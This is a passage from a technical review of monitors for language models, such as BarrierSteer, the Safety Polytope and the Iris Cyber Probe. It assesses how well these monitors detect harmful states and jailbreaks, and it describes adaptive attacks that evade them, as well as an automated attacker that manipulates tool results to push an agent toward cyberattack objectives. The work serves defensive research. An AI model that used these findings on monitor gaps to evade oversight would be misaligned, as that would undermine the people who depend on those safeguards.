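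Attack success on familiar attacks is also a poor measure of how many unsafe states the barriers detect, because it depends on the correction too. In one test on Gemma, the same learned barriers decided when to intervene, but a fixed steering direction replaced BarrierSteer's correction. Attack success was then 18.2% with one fixed method and 12.5% with another, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer, so much of BarrierSteer's success comes from its correction.

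### Fourteen categories of harm

A second experiment, on Qwen2-1.5B, comes closer to testing new kinds of harm. It used WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts sorted into 14 risk categories, from copyright to violence. For each category, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier on 320 harmful prompts and held out another 80. They then tested each barrier on the held-out prompts from all 14 categories, 1,120 in total.

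Without a barrier, 22.8% of the outputs were harmful. With one barrier, the rate averaged 4.7%, ranging from 3.0% for the defamation barrier to 6.6% for the one trained on toxic language. With all 14 combined, it was 0.86%, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over five runs.

The barriers clearly affected categories other than their own. If each had removed all harmful outputs in its own category and none elsewhere, the average rate would have been 22.8% × 13/14, or about 21%. The copyright barrier lowered the overall rate to 5.7%, though only 80 of the 1,120 prompts concerned copyright. Tran and colleagues conclude that a barrier trained on one risk can also reduce harmful output in other categories. This describes the outputs accurately, but it doesn't follow that a copyright barrier can recognise violence.

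A rival explanation is that the steering was so strong that it reduced harmful text by making the model less useful overall. The experiment used *α* = 1, a hundred times the strength used for the main Qwen result on HarmBench. When Tran and colleagues tried *α* = 1 on HarmBench with the same model, it refused 77% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 28%. Its MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%, and guessing would give 25%.

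The scoring would count much of this as success. The HarmBench classifier, a language model fine-tuned to detect whether a response carries out a harmful behaviour, scored the outputs. Under its instructions, reproduced in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), vague, very short and benign outputs do not count as harmful. These rules are reasonable for measuring harm, but they give a garbled answer the same score as a helpful refusal.

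The results for combined barriers also suggest that the steering is blunt. BarrierSteer intervenes whenever any of the 14 barriers is negative, however it merges them, yet with the same barriers the harmful rate ranged from 0.7% to 10.6% depending on the merging rule. The highest rate came from a rule that uses only the two most violated barriers. Setting the smoothing parameter *κ* to 2 or more gave rates of 7.6% to 9.0%, worse than the average for a single barrier.

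The best results came from very small values of *κ*, which make the required correction much larger. Suppose one barrier is at −1 and the other 13 are at 1. With *κ* = 50, the merged barrier is about −1, so at *α* = 1 the step has to raise it by about 1. With *κ* = 0.01, the value used for the 0.86% result, the merged barrier is

−100 ln(e<sup>0.01</sup> + 13e<sup>−0.01</sup>) ≈ −263,

and the step has to raise it by about 263. Tran and colleagues explain the benefit of a small *κ* differently, as taking more of the categories into account. Their HarmBench results for Gemma show a cost, though. At a fixed *α* of 0.2, reducing *κ* from 100 to 1 left success on familiar attacks at 0% but lowered the MMLU score from 71% to 44%.

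These results don't prove that the category barriers flagged too many harmless states, because the HarmBench tests used other barriers, which may have flagged more of them. But the category experiment reported only the harmful rate, with no test of general ability or of refusals on harmless prompts, so that explanation is still possible. A simple check would be to run the copyright barrier on ordinary questions and count how often its value becomes negative.

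A barrier could also learn the difference between refusing and complying, whatever the topic, rather than recognising a category or disrupting everything. The states labelled safe, like those labelled unsafe, came from answers to harmful prompts, and many of the safe answers were presumably refusals. What the barrier learned would carry over to new harms, but it could also flag a model that is complying with a harmless request.

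Despite the 0.86% result, Tran and colleagues don't expect a barrier for one safety concept to generalise perfectly to unrelated harms. They say developers can train new barriers and add them to the old ones.

### One classifier for labels and results

In both experiments, the HarmBench classifier labelled the test responses as well as the training responses, so the barriers can learn its mistakes. If the classifier regularly labels one kind of harmful answer as safe, the recorded harmful rate leaves those answers out, and the experiments cannot show whether the barriers learned the same mistake.

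The classifier is a reasonable choice. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) cites a claim that it agrees with human labels about 5% more often than GPT-4 does. But it can also make a defence look worse than it is by counting harmless answers as harmful. In one example from the same paper, it flagged an answer because it sounded affirmative, although the answer contained no usable plan.

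Missed harms are the greater problem for coverage. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of outputs could increase the share of harmful answers missed by common safety judges by up to 24 percentage points. The size of the model under attack may also affect how easily its outputs can be judged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the outputs of larger models such as Qwen-3-32B easier to judge than those of smaller ones such as Llama-3.1-8B, and all four models in the BarrierSteer tests are small.

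Having people label a sample of the steered outputs would give a better estimate of how many are harmful than correcting the results with the classifier's average error rate. Steering removes outputs like those the classifier flags as harmful, so the harmful outputs that remain are likely to include an unusually large share of the ones it misses.

### New attacks on the Safety Polytope

Chen and colleagues trained the Safety Polytope on only the three most successful attack methods for each model, then tested it on these and on methods left out of training. They held back 20% of the attack prompts for testing, but the same harmful behaviours could appear in both the training and test sets. This split is nearly the reverse of BarrierSteer's.

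The polytope worked well on several unseen attacks. On Ministral-8B, steering reduced the success rates of five methods outside the top three from between 34% and 48% to between 1% and 3%. Chen and colleagues report that steering made outputs incoherent under many attacks, especially on this model, and this may again explain part of the reduction.

Learned barriers cut the success rate of an adaptive attack, also kept out of training, from 60% to 2% on Llama-2-7B and from 100% to 14% on Ministral-8B, but it stayed at 100% on Qwen2-1.5B. Qwen's published average over all attacks is only 11.8% because the other attacks average 0.8%.

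One variant tests detection separately from correction by replacing the next token with "Sorry" whenever the polytope flags a state, instead of steering. The adaptive attack then failed every time on Llama and Ministral, but still succeeded 90% of the time on Qwen. If the polytope had flagged states early in those Qwen answers, most of them should have become refusals, so it probably accepted those states as safe. This is some of the clearest evidence in these experiments of unsafe states that the training data didn't cover. On Ministral, the variant reduced the MMLU score from 63% to 29%, so the polytope flagged many harmless questions as well as the new attack.

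Accuracy on held-out examples did not predict how well steering would work. On Llama, an ordinary neural-network classifier reached 97% accuracy and the polytope 91%. Chen and colleagues used both for steering and tested them against GCG, the strongest of the non-adaptive attacks. GCG succeeded 30% of the time without a defence, 27% against the neural network and 0.4% against the polytope.

Tran and colleagues later repeated the Safety Polytope tests using harmful behaviours that were not in the training data, and the polytope did much worse than in the original tests. Familiar attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Ministral and 6.9% on Llama, slightly more than without a defence. The adaptive attack succeeded 70% and 76% of the time on these models. Tran and colleagues attribute the differences from the original results to their stricter split, which probably accounts for some of the gap.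 But they also chose the steering weights differently. Chen and colleagues had tuned the weights for each model, while Tran and colleagues used one default setting and tried alternatives only on Gemma.

### Geometry-guided constraints

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) developed the polytope further. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers. On Qwen3.5-9B, their flat-sided classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate in the categories they tested. Chen and colleagues had reached 80% to 82% on BeaverTails as a whole, with smaller and older models.

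These test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the accuracy is weak evidence of coverage elsewhere. Results were less favourable on a separate benchmark of 482 prompts, although this test used a weaker model, Qwen2-1.5B. Without a defence, the model blocked 82.4% of the harmful prompts. Adding the flat-sided classifier raised this to 84.1%, stopping about a tenth of the harmful prompts the model had let through. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 96.5% to 89.3%.

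Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat boundaries with cones that enclose clusters of unsafe states. This raised the accuracy of a single classifier for all categories from 94.0% to 95.6%, but it could reduce coverage of new harms. A flat boundary marks everything on one side as unsafe, while a cone with its tip on that boundary and its axis perpendicular to it marks only part of that side. A harm missing from the labels may lie outside the cone. They tested the cones only on BeaverTails, so it is unknown whether this happens.

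They say they did not test adaptive jailbreaks, shifted prompts, harm types missing from BeaverTails, or languages other than English. Tran and colleagues leave broader multilingual and multi-turn tests to future work, along with tests of stronger attacks that take the steering into account.

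## How many labelled examples would it take to cover the unsafe set?

We could avoid relying on extrapolation by labelling so many states that every state lies close to a labelled one. Control engineers have worked out how dense the labels must be to guarantee safety. Labelling that densely is practical in two dimensions, but the number of labels needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a hidden state has thousands. Probes still learn useful boundaries from a few hundred conversations because examples of one kind of harm often help to detect another, though how much they help varies considerably.

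### The epsilon-net condition

*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning barrier functions for machines with known equations of motion, using recordings of an expert operating them safely. The method requires the samples from a region to form an *ε*-net, which means every point of the region has a sample within distance *ε*.

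They also need a Lipschitz constant *L*, a bound on how fast the barrier *b* changes. Moving a distance *r* changes its value by at most *Lr*. Suppose that *b* is −*γ* or less at every sample from an unsafe region, where *γ* > 0 is a margin, and that *ε* < *γ*/*L*. Any state *h* in the region has a sample *h*<sub>*i*</sub> within *ε*, so

*b*(*h*) ≤ *b*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *L*‖*h* − *h*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ ≤ −*γ* + *Lε* < 0.

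The barrier is therefore negative throughout the region, including at states that nobody sampled. Robey and colleagues use a separate *L* for the neighbourhood of each sample, and the inequality must hold for every sample. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the barrier is non-negative around safe samples. A third version of the argument extends the barrier condition, which limits how fast *b* may fall, from the samples to the states between them.

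In their two-dimensional test problem, the unsafe samples formed a net with *ε* = 0.033 and the margin was 0.3, so *L* had to stay below 9. They computed the slope of the learned function at the samples and confirmed that *L* was below 9.

A larger margin doesn't necessarily allow sparser samples. Multiplying the barrier by ten multiplies both *γ* and *L* by ten, so *γ*/*L* stays the same. If a safe sample with *b* ≥ 0 lies at distance *δ* from an unsafe sample with *b* ≤ −*γ*, the barrier changes by at least *γ* over that distance, so *L* is at least *γ*/*δ*. The condition *ε* < *γ*/*L* then requires *ε* < *δ*, so the net must be finer than the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe sample. Robey and colleagues drop safe samples near the boundary to give the barrier more distance over which to fall.

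BarrierSteer's training data would make this difficult, because tokens inherit their response's label. Two answers that open with the same harmless sentence can therefore have very similar early states with opposite labels. Tran and colleagues cite Robey and colleagues as a source for BarrierSteer's loss function, and both methods use hinge penalties on labelled states. But Robey and colleagues then check the distances and slopes, and adjust the margins if the check fails. BarrierSteer has no such step, and adding one would be hard. Computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and the simplest upper bound, the product of the norms of its weight matrices, is usually far too high.

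### Unsafe samples without a list of harms

Robey and colleagues computed their unsafe examples, so nobody had to demonstrate a crash. They drew a ball around each safe demonstration, treated a thin layer around the union of these balls as unsafe, and filled the layer with sample points. In the two-dimensional problem, all of these points were actually safe, but no demonstration had gone there. Gaps in the demonstrations therefore make the controller more cautious. If BarrierSteer's harmful examples have gaps, however, its learned safe set can include harmful states.

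A language-model developer could copy this by flagging every state that is unlike the known safe ones, but harmless use is so varied that this would cause false alarms. Two of the assumptions would also be harder to defend for a language model. The first is that the balls around the safe demonstrations contain only safe states, which an engineer can check for a physical machine against the position of a wall. The second is that the system must pass through the unsafe layer to leave the safe region. A machine that moves continuously has to do this, but a language model's hidden state jumps from one token to the next and could land beyond the layer.

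A formula can supply the labels for known hazards. In a test with two simulated aircraft, Robey and colleagues drew unsafe samples from all states in which the aircraft were closer than 1.1 times the permitted minimum distance. A computer can label as many such points as the net requires, but a human or a trained judge has to label harmful text.

### The cost in high dimensions

Robey and colleagues estimate that covering a set of diameter *r* in *d* dimensions to within *ε* takes on the order of (*r*/*ε*)<sup>*d*</sup> samples. They call this exponential growth undesirable, but argue that expert demonstrations concentrate on a small part of the space. That makes *r* smaller, but the number of samples still grows exponentially with *d*.

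Comparing volumes gives a lower bound. Suppose the region is a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1. A ball of radius *ε* has *ε*<sup>*d*</sup> times its volume, so *N* such balls can cover it only if *Nε*<sup>*d*</sup> ≥ 1, or *N* ≥ (1/*ε*)<sup>*d*</sup>. The table gives this minimum for two values of *ε*.

| Dimensions | Samples needed for *ε* = 0.9 | Samples needed for *ε* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 2 | at least 4 |
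| 10 | at least 3 | at least 1,024 |
| 100 | about 38,000 or more | about 10<sup>30</sup> or more |
| 1,536 | about 10<sup>70</sup> or more | about 10<sup>462</sup> or more |

The last row is the dimension of Qwen2-1.5B's hidden states. Tran and colleagues had 412,082 of these states labelled unsafe. Even if placed perfectly, that many points would need an *ε* of at least 412,082<sup>−1/1,536</sup>, or about 0.99, to cover the unit ball. A single point at the centre covers the ball with *ε* = 1, so the other 412,081 would reduce *ε* by less than 0.01. The real points were also far from evenly spread, with nearly 1,300 for each of the 320 training behaviours.

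Later work on learned barriers has reduced the number of samples needed without removing the exponential growth. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025) trained a barrier for a two-dimensional system on 20,000 samples. They then needed between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on the settings, to check with a net that the controller kept the state inside the learned set. They cut this to between 112,000 and 274,000 by using a coarser net deep inside the set, where the barrier has a larger margin. A formula defined the unsafe set, so nobody had to judge which samples were unsafe.

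*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives a related error bound that shrinks like *N*<sup>−1/(*d*+2)</sup>, where *N* is the number of samples and *d* is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes 2<sup>*d*+2</sup> times as many samples, or 16 times as many in two dimensions and about 10<sup>463</sup> times as many in 1,536.

These figures assume that the unsafe states fill a ball, which they almost certainly don't. If they lay on a surface with only *k* dimensions, *k* would replace *d* in the exponent. With *ε* = 0.5, 412,082 well-placed points could in principle cover a patch comparable to a unit ball in up to 18 dimensions, because 2<sup>18</sup> is about 262,000. With *ε* = 0.1, the limit would be five dimensions. To use this argument, a developer would have to show that every unsafe state lies near the surface, including states from harms that nobody has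 labelled.

### Rare in probability but large in space

In their survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note that finite data cannot capture every possible behaviour of a system. Besides guarantees based on Lipschitz constants, they describe statistical guarantees about new samples from a known distribution, and guarantees that exploit the system's structure.

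Statistical guarantees need far fewer samples. In a bound that Mulagaleti and Del Prete use, if *N* independent samples all pass a test, then with confidence 1 − *θ* the probability that a new sample fails is at most

7 ln(2/*θ*) / (3(*N* − 1)).

Suppose a detector flagged all of 412,082 independent unsafe states that it had not seen in training. We could then be 95% confident that it would miss at most 0.002% of unsafe states from the same distribution, which gives a lower bound on coverage in the sense used earlier. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension.

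A detector can cover almost all states under one distribution and still miss a region nearly as wide as the whole space. For example, if states were distributed uniformly over the unit ball in 1,536 dimensions, a region with 0.002% of the volume could contain a ball of radius 0.993, because 0.993<sup>1,536</sup> is about 0.00002. This may be acceptable for ordinary users if their requests follow the tested distribution. But an attacker searches for states that the detector misses, and those states are no longer rare once the attacker finds them.

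### Simple structure can replace density

An *ε*-net is sufficient for a correct boundary but not necessary. If harm always increased in one known direction, a single unsafe example would show that every state further in that direction is also unsafe. If the true boundary were flat, a probe in 1,536 dimensions would have to learn only 1,537 numbers. The number of independent examples needed for a given average error would then grow roughly in proportion to the dimension, not exponentially.

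Some evidence suggests that flat boundaries capture much of what the usual safety labels measure. In the experiment with 14 categories of harm, Tran and colleagues replaced their neural networks with flat classifiers and kept the rest of the method. With the combined barriers, 2.9% of outputs were harmful, compared with 0.86% for the networks and 22.8% without steering. But the very strong steering may account for part of both reductions, and the experiment tested only categories that the labels included.

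A better way to test for shared structure is to train a probe on some kinds of conversation, test it on others and vary the number of examples. Checkervarty (2026) did this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

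### How many conversations a probe needs

Checkervarty used 14 evaluation sets with 6,462 conversations in total. Four sets cover high-stakes situations, four cover harmful replies and six cover instruction-following. Each set represents a different kind of conversation. One harmful-reply set, for example, has an AI system making decisions in an institution, another has advice on personal dilemmas, and a third has dangerous requests that the assistant either refuses or carries out. Most harmful-reply sets pair a harmful and a harmless reply to the same prompt, so a probe that detects only the topic scores no better than chance on them.

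Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by four language models, usually with eight random draws at each size. A general prompt gave the writing models a definition of the concept and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. The probes read hidden states from Gemma-3-27B-IT, with repeats on three smaller models. Each probe combined its token scores into one score per conversation, so a sample is a whole conversation.

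Probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies needed little training data. With the detailed prompt on Gemma, cutting the training set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.024 for high-stakes situations and 0.055 for harmful replies. For instruction-following, the drop was between 0.076 and 0.208, depending on which model had written the conversations. The concepts ranked in the same order on the smaller models, although on two of them the probes for harmful replies were still improving at 590 conversations.

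To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

*A*(*n*) = *A*<sub>0</sub> + (*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)<sup>−*k*</sup>),

where *A*(*n*) is the AUROC after *n* conversations, *A*<sub>0</sub> the starting level, *A*<sub>1</sub> the level the curve approaches and *k* its steepness. The half-gain size *m* is the number of conversations that produces half of the total improvement. If a probe starts at 0.6 and is heading for 0.9, *m* is the number at which it reaches 0.75. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

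The evaluation set, including the concept it belongs to, explained 42% to 45% of the variation in log *m*. The model that wrote the data, the probed model and the prompt together explained less than 10%. Individual estimates of *m* are rough: the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves that showed a clear gain.

### Transfer between kinds of conversation

Instruction-following could need more data because each kind of failure is harder to learn, or because examples of one kind don't help with the others. To find out, Checkervarty trained three probes for each evaluation set, one on conversations of the same kind as the test, one on a mixture of all kinds, and one on the mixture without the tested kind. Three measures summarise the results:

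- *R* is the half-gain size for the mixture divided by the half-gain size for the tested kind alone. It is 1 if all kinds are equally useful. If only the tested kind is useful, *R* equals the number of kinds in an even mixture.
- *G* is the improvement from the mixture without the tested kind, as a share of the improvement from the full mixture.
- *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

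The table gives medians for generated conversations and for what Checkervarty calls real conversations, which come from the same sources as the evaluation sets. *R* is a median of ratios, so it can differ from the ratio of the two medians beside it.

| Concept | Training data | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixture | *R* | *G* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | Generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
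| High-stakes | Real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | Generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful | Real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | Generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction | Real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

A typical kind of conversation thus needs about 7 to 11 generated examples of its own, or 9 to 17 real ones, to reach half of its improvement, whichever concept it belongs to. The concepts differ mainly in how well examples of one kind of conversation substitute for examples of another. Checkervarty calculates that this difference accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data.

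Probes trained on generated examples of the tested kind levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the concept, even as more were added. Real examples brought every set to 0.99 or above. The generated conversations apparently lacked something that distinguishes the real ones.

Checkervarty suggests using *T* to plan a training set. With *K* kinds of conversation, the estimate is

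*R* ≈ 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*).

For harmful replies on real data, *K* = 4 and *T* = 0.75, so the estimate is 1 + 6 × 0.25 = 2.5, which matches the measured median. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured *R* on 12 of 14 individual evaluation sets with real data and on 8 of 13 with generated data.

The results fit the idea that harm has a simpler structure than the covering calculation assumes, but they don't reduce it to a single direction. For each kind of conversation, Checkervarty computed the direction from the average negative example to the average positive one. For all three concepts, the directions for different kinds of conversation were close to perpendicular. This was true even for high-stakes situations, where a probe trained on one kind worked almost perfectly on the others.

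### Good transfer can leave large gaps

Transfer between kinds is measured as an average, whereas the *ε*-net condition applies to every state. If a detector ranked 98% of unsafe cases above every safe case and the other 2% below every safe case, its AUROC would be 0.98, the same as the best median *T* in the study. It could not catch any of that 2% without flagging every safe case.

*G* also varied between kinds, which the medians don't show. The median *G* for harmful replies was 0.90 on generated data, but for dangerous requests that the assistant either refuses or carries out, it was 0.35. Without examples of their own, these conversations improved only about a third as much as they did with them.

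Transfer can also be much better in one direction than in the other. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals scored near chance on every other kind of instruction failure, yet the other kinds together provided 85% of the improvement in detecting unjustified refusals. Detecting an unlabelled harm depends on transfer from the known kinds to the missing one. When Checkervarty averaged the results in that direction for harmful replies, the median AUROC was 0.73 on generated data and 0.74 on real data, so a typical probe would misrank about a quarter of pairs of harmful and harmless replies.

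### More examples of the known kinds

Suppose that some state of a missing kind of harm is at least a distance *D* from every state produced by the known kinds. Even if a developer collects a million more examples of the known kinds, the nearest one will still be at least *D* away, so the net condition fails whenever *D* ≥ *γ*/*L*. The barrier may still be negative at that state, but only because it happens to extrapolate well.

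Checkervarty's general prompt comes close to testing this. For instruction-following, it called for varied instructions but did not list the kinds of failure in the evaluation sets. With conversations written by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 after 80 examples to 0.71 after 590. With a detailed prompt that listed the kinds of failure, it rose from 0.80 to 0.88. With conversations written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adding examples from the general prompt did help, but the AUROC after 590 was 0.79, compared with 0.93 for the detailed prompt. For harmful replies, where the known kinds transfer better, examples from the general prompt were nearly as good as those from the detailed one.

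A developer can measure *R*, *G* and *T* only for kinds of conversation that somebody has written down. High transfer among these kinds gives some reason to expect transfer to a new kind, if the new kind resembles them about as much as they resemble one another. Once somebody has identified the new kind, covering it may take few labelled examples, since about ten conversations gave half of the possible improvement for a typical kind in this study.

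## Do detectors trained on synthetic data catch real misuse?

Even ten examples of a newly identified harm can be hard to find in actual use, so developers usually ask a language model to write them. Detectors trained on this synthetic data often work well on text that people wrote, including attacks by outside testers. But in one study of cyberattacks, a probe trained only on synthetic sessions did well on new synthetic sessions and much worse on sessions from deployment.

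### Why most training data is synthetic

Harmful requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 concerned biological weapons, an annotator would have to read about a million requests to find ten. Privacy can also prevent a company from showing users' conversations to annotators or keeping them for training. Labelling is difficult too. For example, a network scan may be part of a break-in or of a security test that the network's owner ordered. As Checkervarty points out, the concepts that developers most want to monitor tend to have few labelled conversations.

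A few real examples can still help. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty using very few positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Adding positive examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

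The simplest way to generate a whole training set is with a general prompt like Checkervarty's, which gives a definition and one example. The resulting text may contain words that give away the label. For *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) first asked GPT-4o directly for conversations with high or low stakes, and it relied too heavily on certain words to signal the stakes. They then had it invent varied situations and write requests for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles.

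They also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each request from 1 to 10, along with its confidence, and dropped requests with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. They used a simple classifier that only counts words to help find and remove requests in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the stakes.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues call a conversation high-stakes if the model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states using only the synthetic requests, then tested them on 6,461 cases from six other datasets. Nearly half came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. The rest came from medical transcriptions, conversations between doctors and patients, texts about mental health, synthetic dialogues in which a model uses software tools, and prompts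 written to test models' safety.

The average AUROC was above 0.91, so the probes learned something that applies beyond GPT-4o's writing. But none of the six datasets is a sample of actual misuse. A conversation can be high-stakes without being misuse, as when a doctor discusses a dangerous dose. The safety-testing prompts come closest, but people wrote them to test models rather than to cause harm.

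Recall is also modest, which the AUROC does not show. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. If one request in a thousand were high-stakes, the probe would raise 430 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million requests. These figures are probably optimistic for real traffic, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from the test sets as well as the training set.

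They therefore recommend probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes such a two-stage system. Its first stage can flag a larger share of traffic because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Some of the errors came from the synthetic data. Despite the filtering, phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation. In handwritten tests, a probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". It also failed to flag a request that advocated "responsible money laundering".

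Four of the six datasets had separate development examples, and adding just 32 of these to the probes' training considerably improved their AUROC on those datasets. With more of them, the probes outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted to act as a classifier. Even with 256 development examples, probes trained on both these and the synthetic data did better than probes trained on the development examples alone.

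### Attacks by outside testers

Prompts from people trying to break a defence are closer to misuse. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, presents low-compute detectors for requests about biological weapons. Claude models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, from written descriptions of permitted and restricted content. The team then varied the prompts by translating them, enciphering them or inserting them into jailbreak templates.

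The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 variations on a fixed set of dangerous questions, some using transformations absent from training. Another 2,500 came from external red-teamers who had tried to defeat an earlier set of classifiers. The two best probes outperformed a separate classifier that used 2% as much computation as the main model, but did worse than one that used 9%. A detector made by retraining only the main model's last layer slightly outperformed a classifier that used 25%.

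Validation loss would have been a poor guide to these results. Detectors with only a few retrained layers had a significantly higher loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the partly retrained detectors generalise better to unfamiliar prompts because they are built on a larger model.

This is good evidence that training on synthetic prompts carries over to attacks that people devise, but the red-team test set includes only prompts whose answers another classifier marked as harmful. It therefore omits any prompt that obtained dangerous information in a form that classifier didn't recognise. The red-teamers were also attacking other models and didn't know about these detectors, so they couldn't look for the detectors' weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues say that testing by attackers who target the detectors is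 necessary before anyone takes the results at face value.

### How Reflection AI built its cyber probe

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI (2026) had both synthetic data and data from deployment. Their Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) monitors the company's language model Beam while it works as an agent. Each example is a trace, the record of a whole session with the user's requests, the model's reasoning and answers, and its tool calls and their results. ICP reads Beam's hidden state at one layer and updates a small memory at every token, so its score also depends on earlier tokens.

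Of the 52,387 traces in the training set, 27,994 came from deployment, 17,212 from a synthetic campaign, and 7,181 from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. Alfano and colleagues don't explain how they collected the deployment traces. In the test set, 1,459 of the 3,277 deployment traces, or 45%, contain something harmful. Harm can't be that common in ordinary traffic, so somebody must have selected the traces or collected them from an unusual group of users. If somebody used an earlier monitor to select them, misuse that the monitor missed would be underrepresented.

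The synthetic campaign began with two public catalogues of hacking techniques. For each technique, the team generated both harmful and harmless objectives where possible. Under their policy, developing a patch is always harmless, stealing credentials is always harmful, and scanning a network can be either, depending on the purpose. Each objective came with a description of the computer system in which the agent would work.

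A second language model then played the user and tried to make the agent pursue the objective. It could send messages, change the results of tool calls, return to an earlier point and try again, or restart the session. This persistence matters because a model that always refuses produces no training examples of harmful assistance. The attacker succeeded on 84 of 100 harmful objectives within 256 queries each. PAIR, an older method in which a language model repeatedly revises its attack, succeeded on 54. The final campaign combined the new attacker with PAIR and several other methods to make the attacks more varied.

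In some sessions, tool calls ran in an isolated container, while in others a language model simulated their results. Simulation is cheaper and lets the campaign include systems that would be hard to build, such as a power plant's server, but in long sessions the simulated results can contradict earlier ones.

### Labels for each passage

A trace can contain a harmful request, a refusal and an hour of ordinary programming, so one label for the whole trace gives little information about where the harm is. A language model therefore divided each trace into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. A second process, also based on language models, answered a fixed series of policy questions about each passage, using the earlier parts of the trace as context. When an answer was uncertain, it asked more specific questions or followed both branches. It labelled the passage only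 if every branch led to the same verdict.

In the deployment part of the test set, this rule excluded only the 86 of 65,648 passages that stayed unlabelled, so the test kept nearly all of the difficult cases. The low number could also mean that the process gave confident labels to passages on which people would disagree.

During training, ICP gives each token *t* in a passage a score *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the loss for the passage is a weighted average of the tokens' losses, with weights

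exp(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>/*η*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/*η*).

At *η* = 0.1, the value used for ICP, if a passage has only two tokens, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, their weights are 88% and 12%. A harmful passage therefore needs a high score somewhere but not at every token.

ICP has separate thresholds for requests and for the model's assistance, and it flags a trace if any passage exceeds its threshold. Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds so that ICP would flag at most 1% of the harmless validation traces in the strict setting and at most 5% in the loose setting.

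At the loose setting, ICP caught 93.1% of harmful passages and 94.1% of harmful traces in the test set, with false alarms on 5.4% of harmless traces. At the strict setting, it caught 65.0% of harmful passages and 80.2% of harmful traces. A harmful trace counts as caught if ICP raises an alarm anywhere in it, even late. At the loose setting, ICP raised an alarm by the end of the first harmful passage in 66% of the 2,828 harmful traces. In another 28%, the first alarm came later, when an agent might already have done some damage, and in 6% there was no alarm.

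### From the synthetic campaign to deployment

To test how well synthetic training carries over, Alfano and colleagues trained one version of ICP on 325,469 passages from the campaign alone and another on 316,228 passages from a mixture of campaign, deployment and vendor traces. The two sets were nearly the same size, so the amount of data can't explain a large difference between the two versions.

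They compared the two versions using a partial AUROC, which considers only false-positive rates up to 10% but uses the same scale as the ordinary AUROC. The figures in brackets below are the average recall over those false-positive rates, calculated as 0.05 + 1.9(*A* − 0.5), where *A* is the partial AUROC.

| Training data | Tested on campaign traces | Tested on deployment and vendor traces |
|---|---|---|
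| Campaign only | 0.937 (88%) | 0.698 (43%) |
| Mixed | 0.930 (87%) | 0.836 (69%) |

The mixed data raised the score on deployment and vendor traces by 0.138 and lowered it on campaign traces by only 0.007. For two other probe designs, the gains on deployment and vendor traces were 0.127 and 0.088. A developer who had only synthetic test data would have seen a score of 0.937 without the mixed data and 0.930 with it, and would have chosen the version that did much worse on the other traces. Kramár and colleagues also found that their Gemini probes needed varied training data to generalise broadly.

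The difference between sources remained after training on the full mixed dataset, as the next table shows for the final ICP.

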